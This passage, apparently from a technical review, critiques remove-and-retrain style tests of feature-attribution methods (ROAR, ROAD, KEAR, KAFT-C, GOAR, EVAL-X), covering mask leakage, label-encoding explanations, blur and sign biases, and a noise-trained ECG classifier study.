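In this test, Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on all three small image sets. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the test works, because they expected this ranking from theory. The argument is partly circular, since a test is only needed if theory doesn't already settle which method is best. The expected order also did not hold on ImageNet, where Integrated Gradients did about as well as random removal on a transformer called Swin. Cai and colleagues suggested two plausible causes in the attribution method, but a failure of the test could have produced the same result.

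## Class information in the shape of the removed region

Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, so a retraining test replaces the object in every picture with a patch of the average colour. The retrained network can still classify the pictures by the position of the patch. Its accuracy stays near 100%, as if the removed pixels hadn't mattered, so the good method gets a bad score.

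Rong and colleagues use this example to explain mask leakage, a fault in ROAR and similar tests in which the shape or position of the removed region reveals the class. The mask is a black-and-white picture that shows which pixels the researcher removed.

### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues analysed the problem with mutual information, the measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image after the researcher has filled the holes. The retrained network sees only x′, so its accuracy depends on I(x′; C), which they split into three parts:

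I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The parts are:

- Feature information is what the altered image reveals about the class to someone who already knows the mask. The test is supposed to measure this.
- Mask information is what the mask reveals about the class by itself.
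- The mitigator is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the holes are plainly visible, the mask adds nothing and the mitigator is zero.

The formula comes from calculating in two ways how much information the mask and the altered image together give about the class. If the mask is seen first, it gives I(C; M), and the altered image then adds I(C; x′ | M). If the altered image is seen first, it gives I(x′; C), and the mask then adds I(C; M | x′). The total is the same in either order, so the two sums are equal.

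In the left-or-right task, the class carries 1 bit of information if both sides are equally common. With the average colour as the fill, the mask information is 1 bit. The feature information is 0 because the mask already determines the class, and the mitigator is 0 because the hole is visible. The outcome is therefore 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill matched the background so well that the hole was undetectable, knowing the mask would add 1 bit about the class beyond what the altered image provides, so the mitigator would be 1. The outcome would then be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the good method would be scored correctly.

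An outcome in bits determines only a range for the accuracy of the best possible network. With two equally common classes and an outcome of 0.5 bits, that range is 75% to about 89%.

### What the masks revealed on CIFAR-10

Rong and colleagues measured how much the shape of the removed region reveals about the class in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They explained a ResNet-18 with eight methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and each of these combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. They then trained new networks on the masks alone. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs and 10% for guessing.

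They also checked whether the holes were visible by training a small network with three convolutional layers to mark the pixels they had overwritten with the average colour. The network made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator was close to zero and offset almost none of the mask information.

If a map accurately marks a horse, removing the marked region leaves a horse-shaped hole, so a mask that reveals the class isn't evidence of a bad map.

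The experiment with masks doesn't fully support Rong and colleagues' conclusion that the pixel values hardly matter in such an evaluation. The remaining pixels may contain the same class information as the mask, and the retrained network could have used either. Their figures suggest that the pixels still mattered. When they used a fill that made the holes much harder to see, the accuracy of the retrained networks fell by only 5 to 8 percentage points for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, including a fall from 75.0% to 67.5% with half the pixels removed. Some of the remaining accuracy may still have come from the mask, since the new fill didn't hide it completely.

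Leakage also makes random removal an unfair control. Holes from a real map may contain a lot of information about the class, while random holes contain none, which puts real methods at a disadvantage in the removal test. This may partly explain why the gradient method and Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues didn't train networks on masks alone, so the size of the effect can't be determined from their results.

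If the researcher removes the least important pixels first, high accuracy counts in a method's favour, so leakage raises its score. Rong and colleagues describe a meaningless map for a task with two classes. Under this map, the researcher removes pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network can tell the classes apart from the position of the hole, so the map gets the best possible score.

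Something similar seems to have happened with SmoothGrad. With the average colour as the fill, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants when the most important pixels were removed first, and the best when the least important were removed first. With half the pixels removed, retrained accuracy was 75.0% in the first case and 81.3% in the second. A mask whose shape reveals the class would produce this pattern, because it keeps accuracy high whichever pixels are missing.

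### Filling holes from the neighbouring pixels

The repair is to make the holes hard to find. Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1. If a neighbour is also missing, it enters the formula as another unknown, and a computer solves all the equations together. Suppose two missing pixels, with unknown values l and r, lie side by side across a vertical edge, where the left side has a brightness of 60 and the right side 120. The equations are l = 60 + r/6 and r = 90 + l/6. The solution is about 77 for the left pixel and 103 for the right, so the fill turns a sharp edge into a more gradual one.

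Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the noise, a network could learn to recognise filled pixels because they exactly match the average of their neighbours.

They call the resulting test ROAD (Remove and Debias). It uses this fill and skips the retraining, so it examines the original network.

### How well the tests agree

Rong and colleagues checked the repair by ranking the eight methods at each level of removal and computing rank correlations between different versions of the test. They used CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of Food-101, for which they trained more than 1,000 networks.

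| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, average colour | CIFAR-10, neighbours | Food-101, average colour | Food-101, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most and least important first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
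| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The new fill made the rankings on CIFAR-10 much more consistent. With the average colour, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings, and so did tests with and without retraining. With the new fill, the removal orders agreed fairly well (0.61 with retraining), and retraining hardly changed the ranking (0.84 and 0.94). The four Integrated Gradients variants now ranked the same in both removal orders: SmoothGrad first, then the plain method, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. This is nearly the reverse of the ImageNet result, where SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the others, but the images and the network were also different.

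The case for skipping retraining is strong if the aim is to rank methods. Evaluating one method on the same graphics card took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33.3 seconds with ROAD, or 0.9% of the time. At that rate, evaluating all eight methods takes nearly nine hours with ROAR and about four and a half minutes with ROAD.

Accuracy still depends on whether the network is retrained. With half the pixels removed according to Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, a retrained network reached 67.5% and the original network only 45.6%, although both saw the new fill. Distribution shift therefore still lowers accuracy, though it mostly preserves the ranking, so a ROAD score doesn't measure how much information the missing pixels contained.

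The agreement between removal orders is less reliable. On Food-101, it rose only to 0.26 with retraining. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' scores on Food-101 were often very close, so small differences could change the ranking. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses ROAD to test a new attribution method, tests only the order that removes the most important pixels first, on the grounds that both orders give the same results, a claim the Food-101 figures don't support.

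The cause of the remaining disagreement is also unclear. Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage accounts for a major share of the original inconsistency. They also tried filling the holes with an image generator, which hid them even better than the neighbouring pixels did. If leakage were the main cause, this should have produced the best agreement between removal orders, but the correlation on CIFAR-10 was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without it. The result weakens the leakage explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the generator sometimes invented details, such as new patterns on a dog's body, that may have caused errors of their own.

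Rong and colleagues note that some disagreement may be legitimate, because one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones. The published standard deviations, about 0.01 on CIFAR-10, measure only the variation between repeated runs. The eight methods are all variants of two basic ones, and a more varied set could give quite different correlations.

### Using ROAD on other data

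Researchers have since used ROAD on larger images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* applies it to three ImageNet networks as a check against leakage. Repeating the test with different random noise and removal orders barely changed the scores, with standard deviations of 0.003 or less. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applies it to satellite images of fire-damaged land, and cautions that ROAD reduces some side effects of removing features but doesn't eliminate every effect of distribution shift.

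Agreement between versions of a test doesn't show that it measures faithfulness. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence by scoring deliberately useless maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They combined the two removal orders into one score by subtraction, as Blücher and colleagues did. One of the useless maps gave every pixel 0.5, except for a single 0 and a single 1. This map scored about as well as real ones on Average Drop, a popular measure of how much confidence falls when the image is multiplied by the map. All the useless maps scored low on ROAD. This is a fairly easy test for ROAD, since confidence should be about the same in both removal orders when a map barely ranks the pixels.

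In their other test, Domeniconi and colleagues used artificial images of small shapes on busy backgrounds, where the background gave no clue to the class. The networks were about 99% accurate, so they assumed that a correct map marks the shape. ROAD scores tracked the maps' overlap with the shapes better than Average Drop scores did. But a network may recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map would then mark only that corner. ROAD also uses only the order of the pixels, so it can't distinguish a map that marks one area strongly from one that colours half the image but ranks the pixels in the same order. It can also score maps higher for being blurry.

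The fill may not suit medical data. It works on photographs because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. On a large scan, a hole that covers a whole tumour would become a smooth patch in grainy tissue, and a network could probably learn to spot it. In a heart trace, each time step has only two neighbours, so the equivalent fill would be nearly a straight line across the gap. The line would be obvious if it replaced the sharp spike of a heartbeat, and the network might even treat it as a missed beat. Rong and colleagues did not test the fill on scans or signals.

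Cai and colleagues object to new fills for a different reason. A blend of neighbouring pixels doesn't match the reference that a method such as Integrated Gradients uses, so the test makes a different comparison from the one the map was meant to explain.

They also describe a leak of class information that no choice of fill can prevent if the network is retrained. Suppose both cats and dogs can have pointed ears, but a network treats pointed ears as evidence for "cat" and against "dog". In photographs of cats, the ears get high attributions and the researcher removes them. In photographs of dogs, the ears get negative attributions and stay. After the removal, only dogs have pointed ears, so a network retrained on the altered photographs can use them to recognise dogs. ROAD avoids this problem because it tests the original network without retraining it.

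### Explanations that encode the label

A map can leak the class by accident, as in the left-or-right task, but some attribution methods learn to leak it, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. These methods train two networks together. A selector picks a few features of each input as important, and a predictor predicts the class from those features alone. Training favours accurate predictions from as few features as possible. The easiest way to achieve this is for the selector to identify the class itself and pick a feature whose position encodes it, while the predictor learns to infer the class from that position.

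One such method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. In a check they call EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues then gave the same pixels to a separate network that had trained on images with random pixels hidden and so had never learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, accuracy was 75.0% with L2X's predictor and 54.0% with the separate network, and guessing would give about 50%.

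In this case, experts noticed that something was wrong. Two radiologists ranked explanations from four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57. REAL-X, a new method whose predictor trains on random selections, averaged 1.08.

A retraining test that keeps only the selected features would miss the problem, because the new network can learn the code just as the predictor did. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning the network on random masks that don't depend on the explanation.

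Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) later gave a general definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes the label if the choice of features helps to predict the label even when the values of those features are already known. In their example, a method for explaining whether a patient has pneumonia or a cold selects the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Anyone who knows this rule can make the diagnosis from the selection, although neither feature is related to pneumonia.

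The definition also covers explanations that leave out the feature that determines which other features matter. For example, a network might predict whether a patient with chest pain will die. Images of the heart are informative if a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if the test is normal. An explanation that shows only the relevant image leaves out the blood test that determined which image mattered.

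Puli and colleagues proved that ROAR can give such an explanation the best possible score. They confirmed this with pictures made up of two animal photographs and patches of colour, where the colour determined which animal gave the label. An explanation that showed only the relevant animal got the same ROAR score, 0.69, as one that also showed the colour. REAL-X, the method that the radiologists had preferred, left out the colour on every picture, so it could also encode the label.

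EVAL-X scored the incomplete explanation (−0.41) below the complete one (−0.34) but above an honest explanation that always showed the same animal (−0.61). *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) also found that explanations of film reviews could pass EVAL-X while encoding the label, by selecting words that usually go with that label. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. With the penalty, all the encoding explanations in their tests scored below the honest ones. The penalty depends on additional trained networks, whose errors can distort it.

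Researchers can also introduce a leak by explaining the correct class. Class-specific methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM give low scores to features that count against the class. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) describe a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might suggest a 55% chance of readmission, but if the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. When they explained the correct class for heart traces, retinal photographs and discharge notes, many methods' top-ranked features predicted the class better than the complete input did. Explaining the class that the network predicted prevents this on average, although the explanation can still make that prediction look more certain than it is.

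## What retraining scores reward besides faithfulness

Besides mask leakage, a retraining score is distorted by how blurry the map is and how pixels with negative attributions are handled. Either can raise or lower the score without the map describing the network any better or worse.

### Blurring a map improves its score

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested ROAR by blurring attribution maps with two filters. Max-pooling replaces each pixel's attribution with the highest value in the 3 × 3 square around it. A Gaussian filter replaces it with a weighted average of the surrounding values, in which the closest pixels count most. Neither filter uses the photograph or the network.

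They removed the top-ranked 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, retrained, and compared the accuracy with that from the original maps. The images came from CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CUB-200 (200 species of birds). Most of the maps came from squared versions of familiar methods, including the gradient method, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

In the 2026 workshop version of the paper, max-pooling improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and the Gaussian filter improved it in 76. They improved the ROAD score in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons respectively, so making the removed pixels harder to detect doesn't remove the effect.

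The 81 comparisons are not independent, since the same maps appear at several levels of removal. The counts also don't show the size of the gains, which were largest on the bird images. Grad-CAM gave mixed results, probably because its maps are so coarse that a filter a few pixels wide hardly changes them.

Song and colleagues also measured blurriness directly by each mask's total variation, the sum of the changes between neighbouring pixels. Four removed pixels in a 2 × 2 square have eight sides that border remaining pixels, while four isolated ones have 16, so the square has half the total variation. Across attribution methods, with no filter applied, total variation accounted for between 82% and 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy, depending on the image set and the level of removal. Scores also improved when the filters changed only the blurriness of each map, which suggests that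 the relationship isn't just a result of better methods producing smoother maps.

### Why connected holes do more damage

On the bird photographs, Song and colleagues compared two random masks, one of scattered pixels and one a single rectangle. When they removed 90% of each photograph and retrained the network, accuracy was 61.95% with scattered pixels and 5.33% with the rectangle. Even a rectangle covering only 30% of the photograph lowered accuracy to 43.84%, further than removing 90% of the pixels at random did. Neither mask contains any information about the network, so they are equally bad explanations.

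Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can estimate a missing pixel from the ones around it. If 90% of the pixels are removed at random, the chance that at least one of a missing pixel's eight neighbours remains is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If a square block covers 90% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels instead, fewer than 2% of the missing pixels have a remaining neighbour. The remaining pixels form a narrow strip along the edges, which is mostly background.

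ROAR usually uses scattered random masks as its control, so a method that produces smooth maps can beat the control partly because of the shape of its holes. This may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects in the original ROAR study. That study had no control with connected random holes, so it can't show how much of their success came from finding the right pixels.

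### The data processing inequality

Song and colleagues base their objection on a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. It states that processing a message can't add information about where the message came from. A photocopy of a letter can't reveal more about the writer than the letter itself does. Here the network is the source, the attribution map is the letter and the blurred map is the photocopy. For a given image x,

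I(network; blurred map | x) ≤ I(network; map | x)

where I is mutual information. The same limit applies to anything made from the blurred map and the image, including the mask and the altered photograph. If blurring improves the score anyway, the score must be responding to something other than the amount of information about the network.

They illustrate this with two features and a label that equals the first one (Y = X₁). One way to work the example through is to let both features be independent coin flips and to have the test remove one of them. Suppose there are two models, a good one that uses x₁ and a badly trained one that uses x₂. A faithful map marks whichever feature the model uses:

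1. For the good model, the researcher removes x₁. The retrained model sees only x₂, which says nothing about the label, so its accuracy is 50%.
2. For the bad model, the researcher removes x₂. The retrained model reads the label from x₁, and its accuracy is 100%.
3. The average over the two models is 75%.
4. Now the researcher discards the map and always marks x₁. Accuracy is 50% for both models, which is the best possible ROAR score.

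The new map is the same for both models, so it contains no information about either. It scores better because the data contain the label in x₁. Blurring seems to work similarly, since it relies on neighbouring pixels in photographs being alike.

The theorem alone doesn't settle whether the score is biased, because it concerns how much information a map contains, not how well the map presents it. Suppose a program reverses a perfect ranking, so that the most important pixel comes last. Reversing the map again adds no information, yet it turns a terrible explanation into a perfect one. Blurring might likewise improve a speckled map by averaging out noise, in which case part of the higher score would be deserved. The comparison between random pixels and random rectangles is stronger evidence of a bias, because neither mask has anything for a filter to clean up.

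According to the abstract of the workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a better ROAR ranking is not, by itself, evidence that a map carries more information about the model. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the total variation of the maps next to the scores rather than abandoning ROAR or ROAD. They also warn that their experiments cover only images. In text, for example, neighbouring words are not near-copies of each other.

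*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports that its method had the best ROAR result of all the methods compared. If the method's maps are also smoother than the others, blurriness could explain part of that lead, and the paper's additional check with ROAD would not reveal this.

### Negative attributions that stay in the image

Cai and colleagues focus on pixels with negative attributions, which ROAR removes last even though a strongly negative pixel is relevant as evidence for some other class. They call the resulting distortion the sign issue.

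In the example of the pointed ears, ROAR removes the ears from the cats and leaves them on the dogs. Suppose the dataset has 100 photographs of each of ten kinds of animals, and that all the cats and half the dogs have pointed ears, and no other animals do. Before removal, 150 photographs show pointed ears, and a third of those are of dogs. Afterwards, only 50 photographs show them, all of dogs. Pointed ears now give 0.19 bits of information about whether the animal is a dog, up from 0.06, and the retrained network can use that information.

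Cai and colleagues present a proof that this information always rises for such shared features, but the claim seems too strong. If there are only three kinds of animals, and all the cats and a tenth of the dogs have pointed ears, the information falls from 0.13 to 0.05 bits. Pointed ears were originally good evidence that an animal was not a dog, and removing the cats' ears removes that evidence. The practical problem remains, because the retrained network still gets a clue that a perfect removal would eliminate.

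Parts of the object that support the correct class can also get negative attributions. A classifier's final step is a softmax over the raw scores of all the classes, so a feature can raise a class's raw score and still lower its probability. For example, raw scores of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" give "dog" a probability of 73%. If a patch of fur adds 1 to "dog" and 1.5 to "cat", the probability of "dog" falls to 62%. The fur then gets a negative attribution and is left in the image.

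When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from images of handwritten digits, using Integrated Gradients to choose which ones, the negative pixels left in a 7 formed a 1, and those left in a 9 formed a 4. A network retrained on such images can learn to classify this kind of 4 as a 9.

### Keeping pixels and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues propose several replacements for ROAR:

- **|ROAR|** ranks pixels by the size of their attributions and ignores the sign, so strongly negative pixels go early too. Redundant pixels that the network doesn't use can still distort it.
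- **KEAR** (keep and retrain) removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and trains a new network on the top-ranked ones. High accuracy is good.
- **KAFT** (keep and fine-tune) also keeps the top-ranked pixels, but continues training the explained network on a sample of the altered images.
- **KAFT-C** fine-tunes only the final layer and freezes the rest.

KAFT-C is 100 times faster than KEAR if it uses a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training rounds, but the actual speed-up depends on how long the original training took. In the small experiments, KAFT-C used 10% of the images for 10 rounds, while full training took 30 rounds for handwritten digits, 80 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Measured by the number of images processed, KAFT-C was 30, 80 and 300 times faster.

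Hooker and colleagues discounted KEAR, the keep version of ROAR, because it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the original comparison mixed two kinds of map. Squared maps have no negative values, so ROAR already works like |ROAR| for them, while signed maps are affected by the sign issue. The large gaps between the two groups made ROAR look better at separating methods than it was. The 2026 taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents KEAR as ROAR's counterpart and defends both on the same grounds.

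The table shows accuracy, in percent, with 90% of the pixels removed. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Images | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ROAR (lower is better) | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| Handwritten digits | KEAR (higher is better) | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| Handwritten digits | KAFT-C (higher is better) | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
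| CIFAR-10 | ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | KEAR | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | KAFT-C | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
| STL-10 | ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL-10 | KEAR | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |
| STL-10 | KAFT-C | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |

The keep tests rank the methods in the same order on all three image sets, while ROAR does not. Some of the gaps in score are too small to be meaningful. Under KEAR, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are practically tied on CIFAR-10, and the gradient method is no better than random on STL-10.

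In the ROAR and KEAR rows with 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR trains on the bottom 10% and KEAR on the top 10%. Cai and colleagues suggest that with a good method, the top pixels should train a better network. Integrated Gradients passes this test on all three image sets, but the gradient method and SmoothGrad pass only on the digits. On the photographs, their bottom pixels trained a slightly better network than their top ones. The sign issue may be partly a fault of the test, but it also suggests that the sign of a plain gradient is a poor guide to which pixels support the prediction.

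On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used KAFT-C with a ResNet50, and two popular methods, the gradient method and SmoothGrad, again did worse than random for much of the test. With half the pixels removed, accuracy was 38.11% for random removal, 32.43% for the gradient method and 31.85% for SmoothGrad, compared with 50.13% for Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad overtook random only when at least 70% of the pixels were gone. A likely reason is that a keep test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. In a signed map these are the strongly negative pixels, not the irrelevant ones, so if the signs mean little, the test starts by deleting important pixels.

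### Whether the repairs remove the blur bias

None of these studies directly checked whether KEAR, KAFT or KAFT-C give blurred maps higher scores. Cai and colleagues report no test with blurred maps, and Song and colleagues applied their filters only to ROAR and ROAD. The published results still give some indication.

KEAR also fails on the two-feature example. When the bad model uses x₂, a faithful map keeps x₂, and the retrained model is only 50% accurate. The empty map keeps x₁, and the retrained model is 100% accurate. KAFT-C does better, though it still can't tell the two maps apart. It freezes most of the bad model, and the frozen layers ignore x₁, so keeping that feature doesn't help and both maps score 50%.

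The effect of a blurry map is harder to predict for photographs. Under KEAR, blur might lower the score, because a blurry map keeps a few solid patches, and the new network can learn less from these than from scattered pixels. This fits the weak results of SmoothGrad-Squared in the keep version of the original ImageNet study.

Under KAFT-C, the bias could reverse again. A random 10% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 gave 63.34% accuracy with full retraining, but only 42.17% with KAFT and 19.12% with KAFT-C, although the pixels contain the same information in all three tests. A frozen network has not been trained on scattered pixels, and it would probably classify a solid patch more accurately if the patch looked like part of an ordinary photograph. Freezing the layers keeps the tested network close to the one being explained, but brings back some of the distribution shift that retraining was meant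 to remove.

On the Swin transformer, plain Integrated Gradients did little better than random, but averaging it over noisy copies of the image raised its accuracy under KAFT-C from 9.92% to 42.92% with 90% of the pixels removed. Cai and colleagues think the noise prevents contributions from cancelling out. For example, if the score is (x₁ − x₂)², both inputs matter, but the score stays at zero along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives neither input any credit. Noise moves the path off that line. However, averaging may also make the maps smoother, which could raise the score without making them more faithful. Applying a Gaussian filter to the plain maps and repeating the test would help separate the two explanations, and with KAFT-C this would take little computation.

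Together, the two critiques may explain why maps in the original ROAR study needed both squaring and averaging to do well. Squaring removes the negative signs, which can lower a map's score, and averaging the squared maps probably makes them smoother, which can raise it. The maps could therefore score better without necessarily being more faithful. This is a guess, since neither group tested it.

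Keeping pixels also doesn't solve the problem of explanations that encode the label. Puli and colleagues analyse an example with three coin flips, a, b and c, in which the label matches a 90% of the time if c is 1 and matches b 90% of the time if c is 0. An explanation that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 hides c, even though c determines which of the other two matters. In a keep test, the new model can infer c from which feature is present, so it is right 90% of the time, as often as with the full input. An explanation that always shows a, and so reveals nothing about c, would allow only 70%.

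### Tests with deliberately worsened maps

Zheng and colleagues provide independent evidence in favour of keeping pixels. They took maps from SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM and replaced them with noise in six steps, from none of each map to all of it. More noise should make an explanation worse, so the correct order of the maps is known. They then checked whether retraining tests recovered that order on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two sets of small photographs.

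When they kept the top-ranked pixels, the rank correlation with the correct order was 1.00, a perfect match, for both methods on both image sets. When they removed the top-ranked pixels, as ROAR does, the order was only partly correct for SmoothGrad-Squared (0.66 and 0.83). For Grad-CAM, it was nearly reversed on CIFAR-100 (−0.99) and mostly reversed on Tiny ImageNet (−0.63).

This is a fairly easy test, because the worst map is pure noise. Keeping pixels also gave the correct order without any retraining, so the result supports the order of removal more than KEAR as a whole. The advantage also did not extend to all kinds of data. On sensor readings from boilers, keeping the top-ranked features gave a correlation of only 0.36, while removing them gave almost perfect agreement.

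The Grad-CAM result also shows that blur doesn't always improve the score. Noise breaks up Grad-CAM's smooth regions, which should have worsened its ROAR score, but the score improved. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage in general. A smooth hole may reveal the class by following the object's outline, while a random rectangle destroys just as much of the picture without revealing the class. How the two effects balance may depend on the images and the method.

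Their own repair is to fine-tune the network on randomly masked inputs. The test then never removes more of an input than was removed in training, and one fine-tuned network can test every attribution method. This repair recovered the correct order in all the image tests except Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 with the top-ranked pixels removed, where agreement was 0.60.

### Shifting the image instead of blanking pixels

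*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) treats an attribution map as a direction in which to move the image, instead of removing pixels. Junghoon Seo worked on both this paper and the blur study.

One criticism of ROAR is that it either blanks a pixel completely or leaves it unchanged. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One map gives the pixels importances of 1, 2 and 0, which matches the real difference, and another gives them 2, 1 and 0. Under either map, the images can still be told apart after the first removal but not after the second, so ROAR gives both maps the same score.

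GOAR instead subtracts a multiple of the whole map from the image:

new image = x − λv

where v is the attribution map and λ sets the size of the step. This creates a new leak, because the subtracted map can leave a pattern that a retrained network learns to recognise. Park and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the shifted image and have a diffusion model clean it up, so that it looks like an ordinary image again. They then retrain and count how many images the network has misclassified at any step size so far. They count cumulatively because an image that moves far enough can become recognisable again.

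GOAR was checked on tables of data with simple models such as logistic regression, whose weights show what the model relies on. On three datasets, GOAR scores had correlations of between 0.66 and 0.97 with how well each method picked out the right features. ROAR's correlations were between −0.63 and −0.87, so it tended to give higher scores to the worse methods.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. In logistic regression, the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by a constant, so the gradient method gets a perfect score by definition. GOAR also favors gradients, because the gradient is the direction in which a small step changes the model's score fastest. Methods that multiply weights by input values measure something slightly different, so they score lower both against the answer key and on GOAR.

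The diffusion model is another weak point. Without it, every attribution method did worse than random on the image sets, and the retrained networks had learned grid-like patterns left by the maps. The results therefore depend heavily on how well the diffusion model removes these patterns. Cai and colleagues object that researchers can't precisely control what a generative model changes in the image, which makes the test hard to interpret. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning may fail when a map leaves smooth, large-scale traces. Blurry maps are most likely to leave such traces, which might put them at a disadvantage, but the paper includes no test with blurred maps.

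GOAR and KAFT-C also rank methods differently. The gradient method and SmoothGrad consistently ranked highest on the datasets that Park and colleagues tried. In the small image experiments of Cai and colleagues, Integrated Gradients ranked first and the gradient method last. Both groups tested CIFAR-10, but with different networks.

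## Training a heart-trace classifier on corrupted signals

Retraining tests change the network after someone has explained it, so their scores partly reflect a different network. In a March 2023 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Turbé and colleagues instead trained networks on signals that already contained patches of noise, then explained those same networks and tested the explanations with the same kind of noise. They aimed to avoid all three of human judgement, distribution shift and retraining.

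Their medical data were electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels called leads. Of the 6,877 recordings, 1,857 came from patients with right bundle branch block, a fault that delays the electrical signal to the right side of the heart. The networks had to detect this fault. The researchers cleaned each recording and averaged its heartbeats, so the networks received one 0.9-second beat per lead. They also used signals from a car component, some of them faulty, and a set of artificial signals.

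### Noise during training

For each batch of training signals, the program randomly picks the share of the signal to corrupt, from 0 to 80%, and the length of the blocks, from 1 to 7 time steps. It then overwrites blocks of that length with random noise on the same scale as the signals. For example, corrupting 40% of an artificial signal with 3,000 values in blocks of five steps takes about 240 blocks. The positions of the blocks also change from batch to batch.

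Turbé and colleagues based these limits on the attribution maps, in which positive attributions rarely covered more than 80% of a signal and runs of high attributions were mostly 1 to 7 steps long. The researchers argue that because the network was trained on corrupted signals, a fall in its confidence during the test must reflect lost information rather than distribution shift.

The researchers trained a convolutional network, a transformer and a Bi-LSTM, an older type of network that reads a signal step by step in both directions. On the heart traces, all three were right on 94% to 96% of the test cases. Always answering "no block" would be right on about 73%. The study doesn't report how accurate the same networks are when trained without noise, so we don't know whether training with noise reduces accuracy, or by how much.

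### The two scores

Both scores start from the relative drop in the network's confidence:

drop = [S(X) − S(corrupted X)] / S(X)

S(X) is the probability the network assigns to a class for signal X. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the relative drop is 0.67. The researchers rank the time steps with positive attributions, corrupt the top 5%, 15% and so on up to 100% of them, and plot the relative drop against the share of the whole signal that is noise. The first score is the area under this curve, and a high value is good.

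The curve stops when the positive attributions run out, so the researchers extend it to the right as a flat line. Suppose a map gives positive attributions to 40% of the steps, and the drop grows linearly to 0.8 as those steps are corrupted. The measured part of the curve contributes 0.16 and the flat part 0.48, for a score of 0.64. A map that achieved the same drop with only 10% of the steps would score 0.76. Maps that pick out a few decisive steps therefore score higher, as the researchers intended. But in the first example, three quarters of the score comes from levels of corruption that the researchers did not test.

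The second score also uses the area under the curve when the least relevant steps go first, which should be small:

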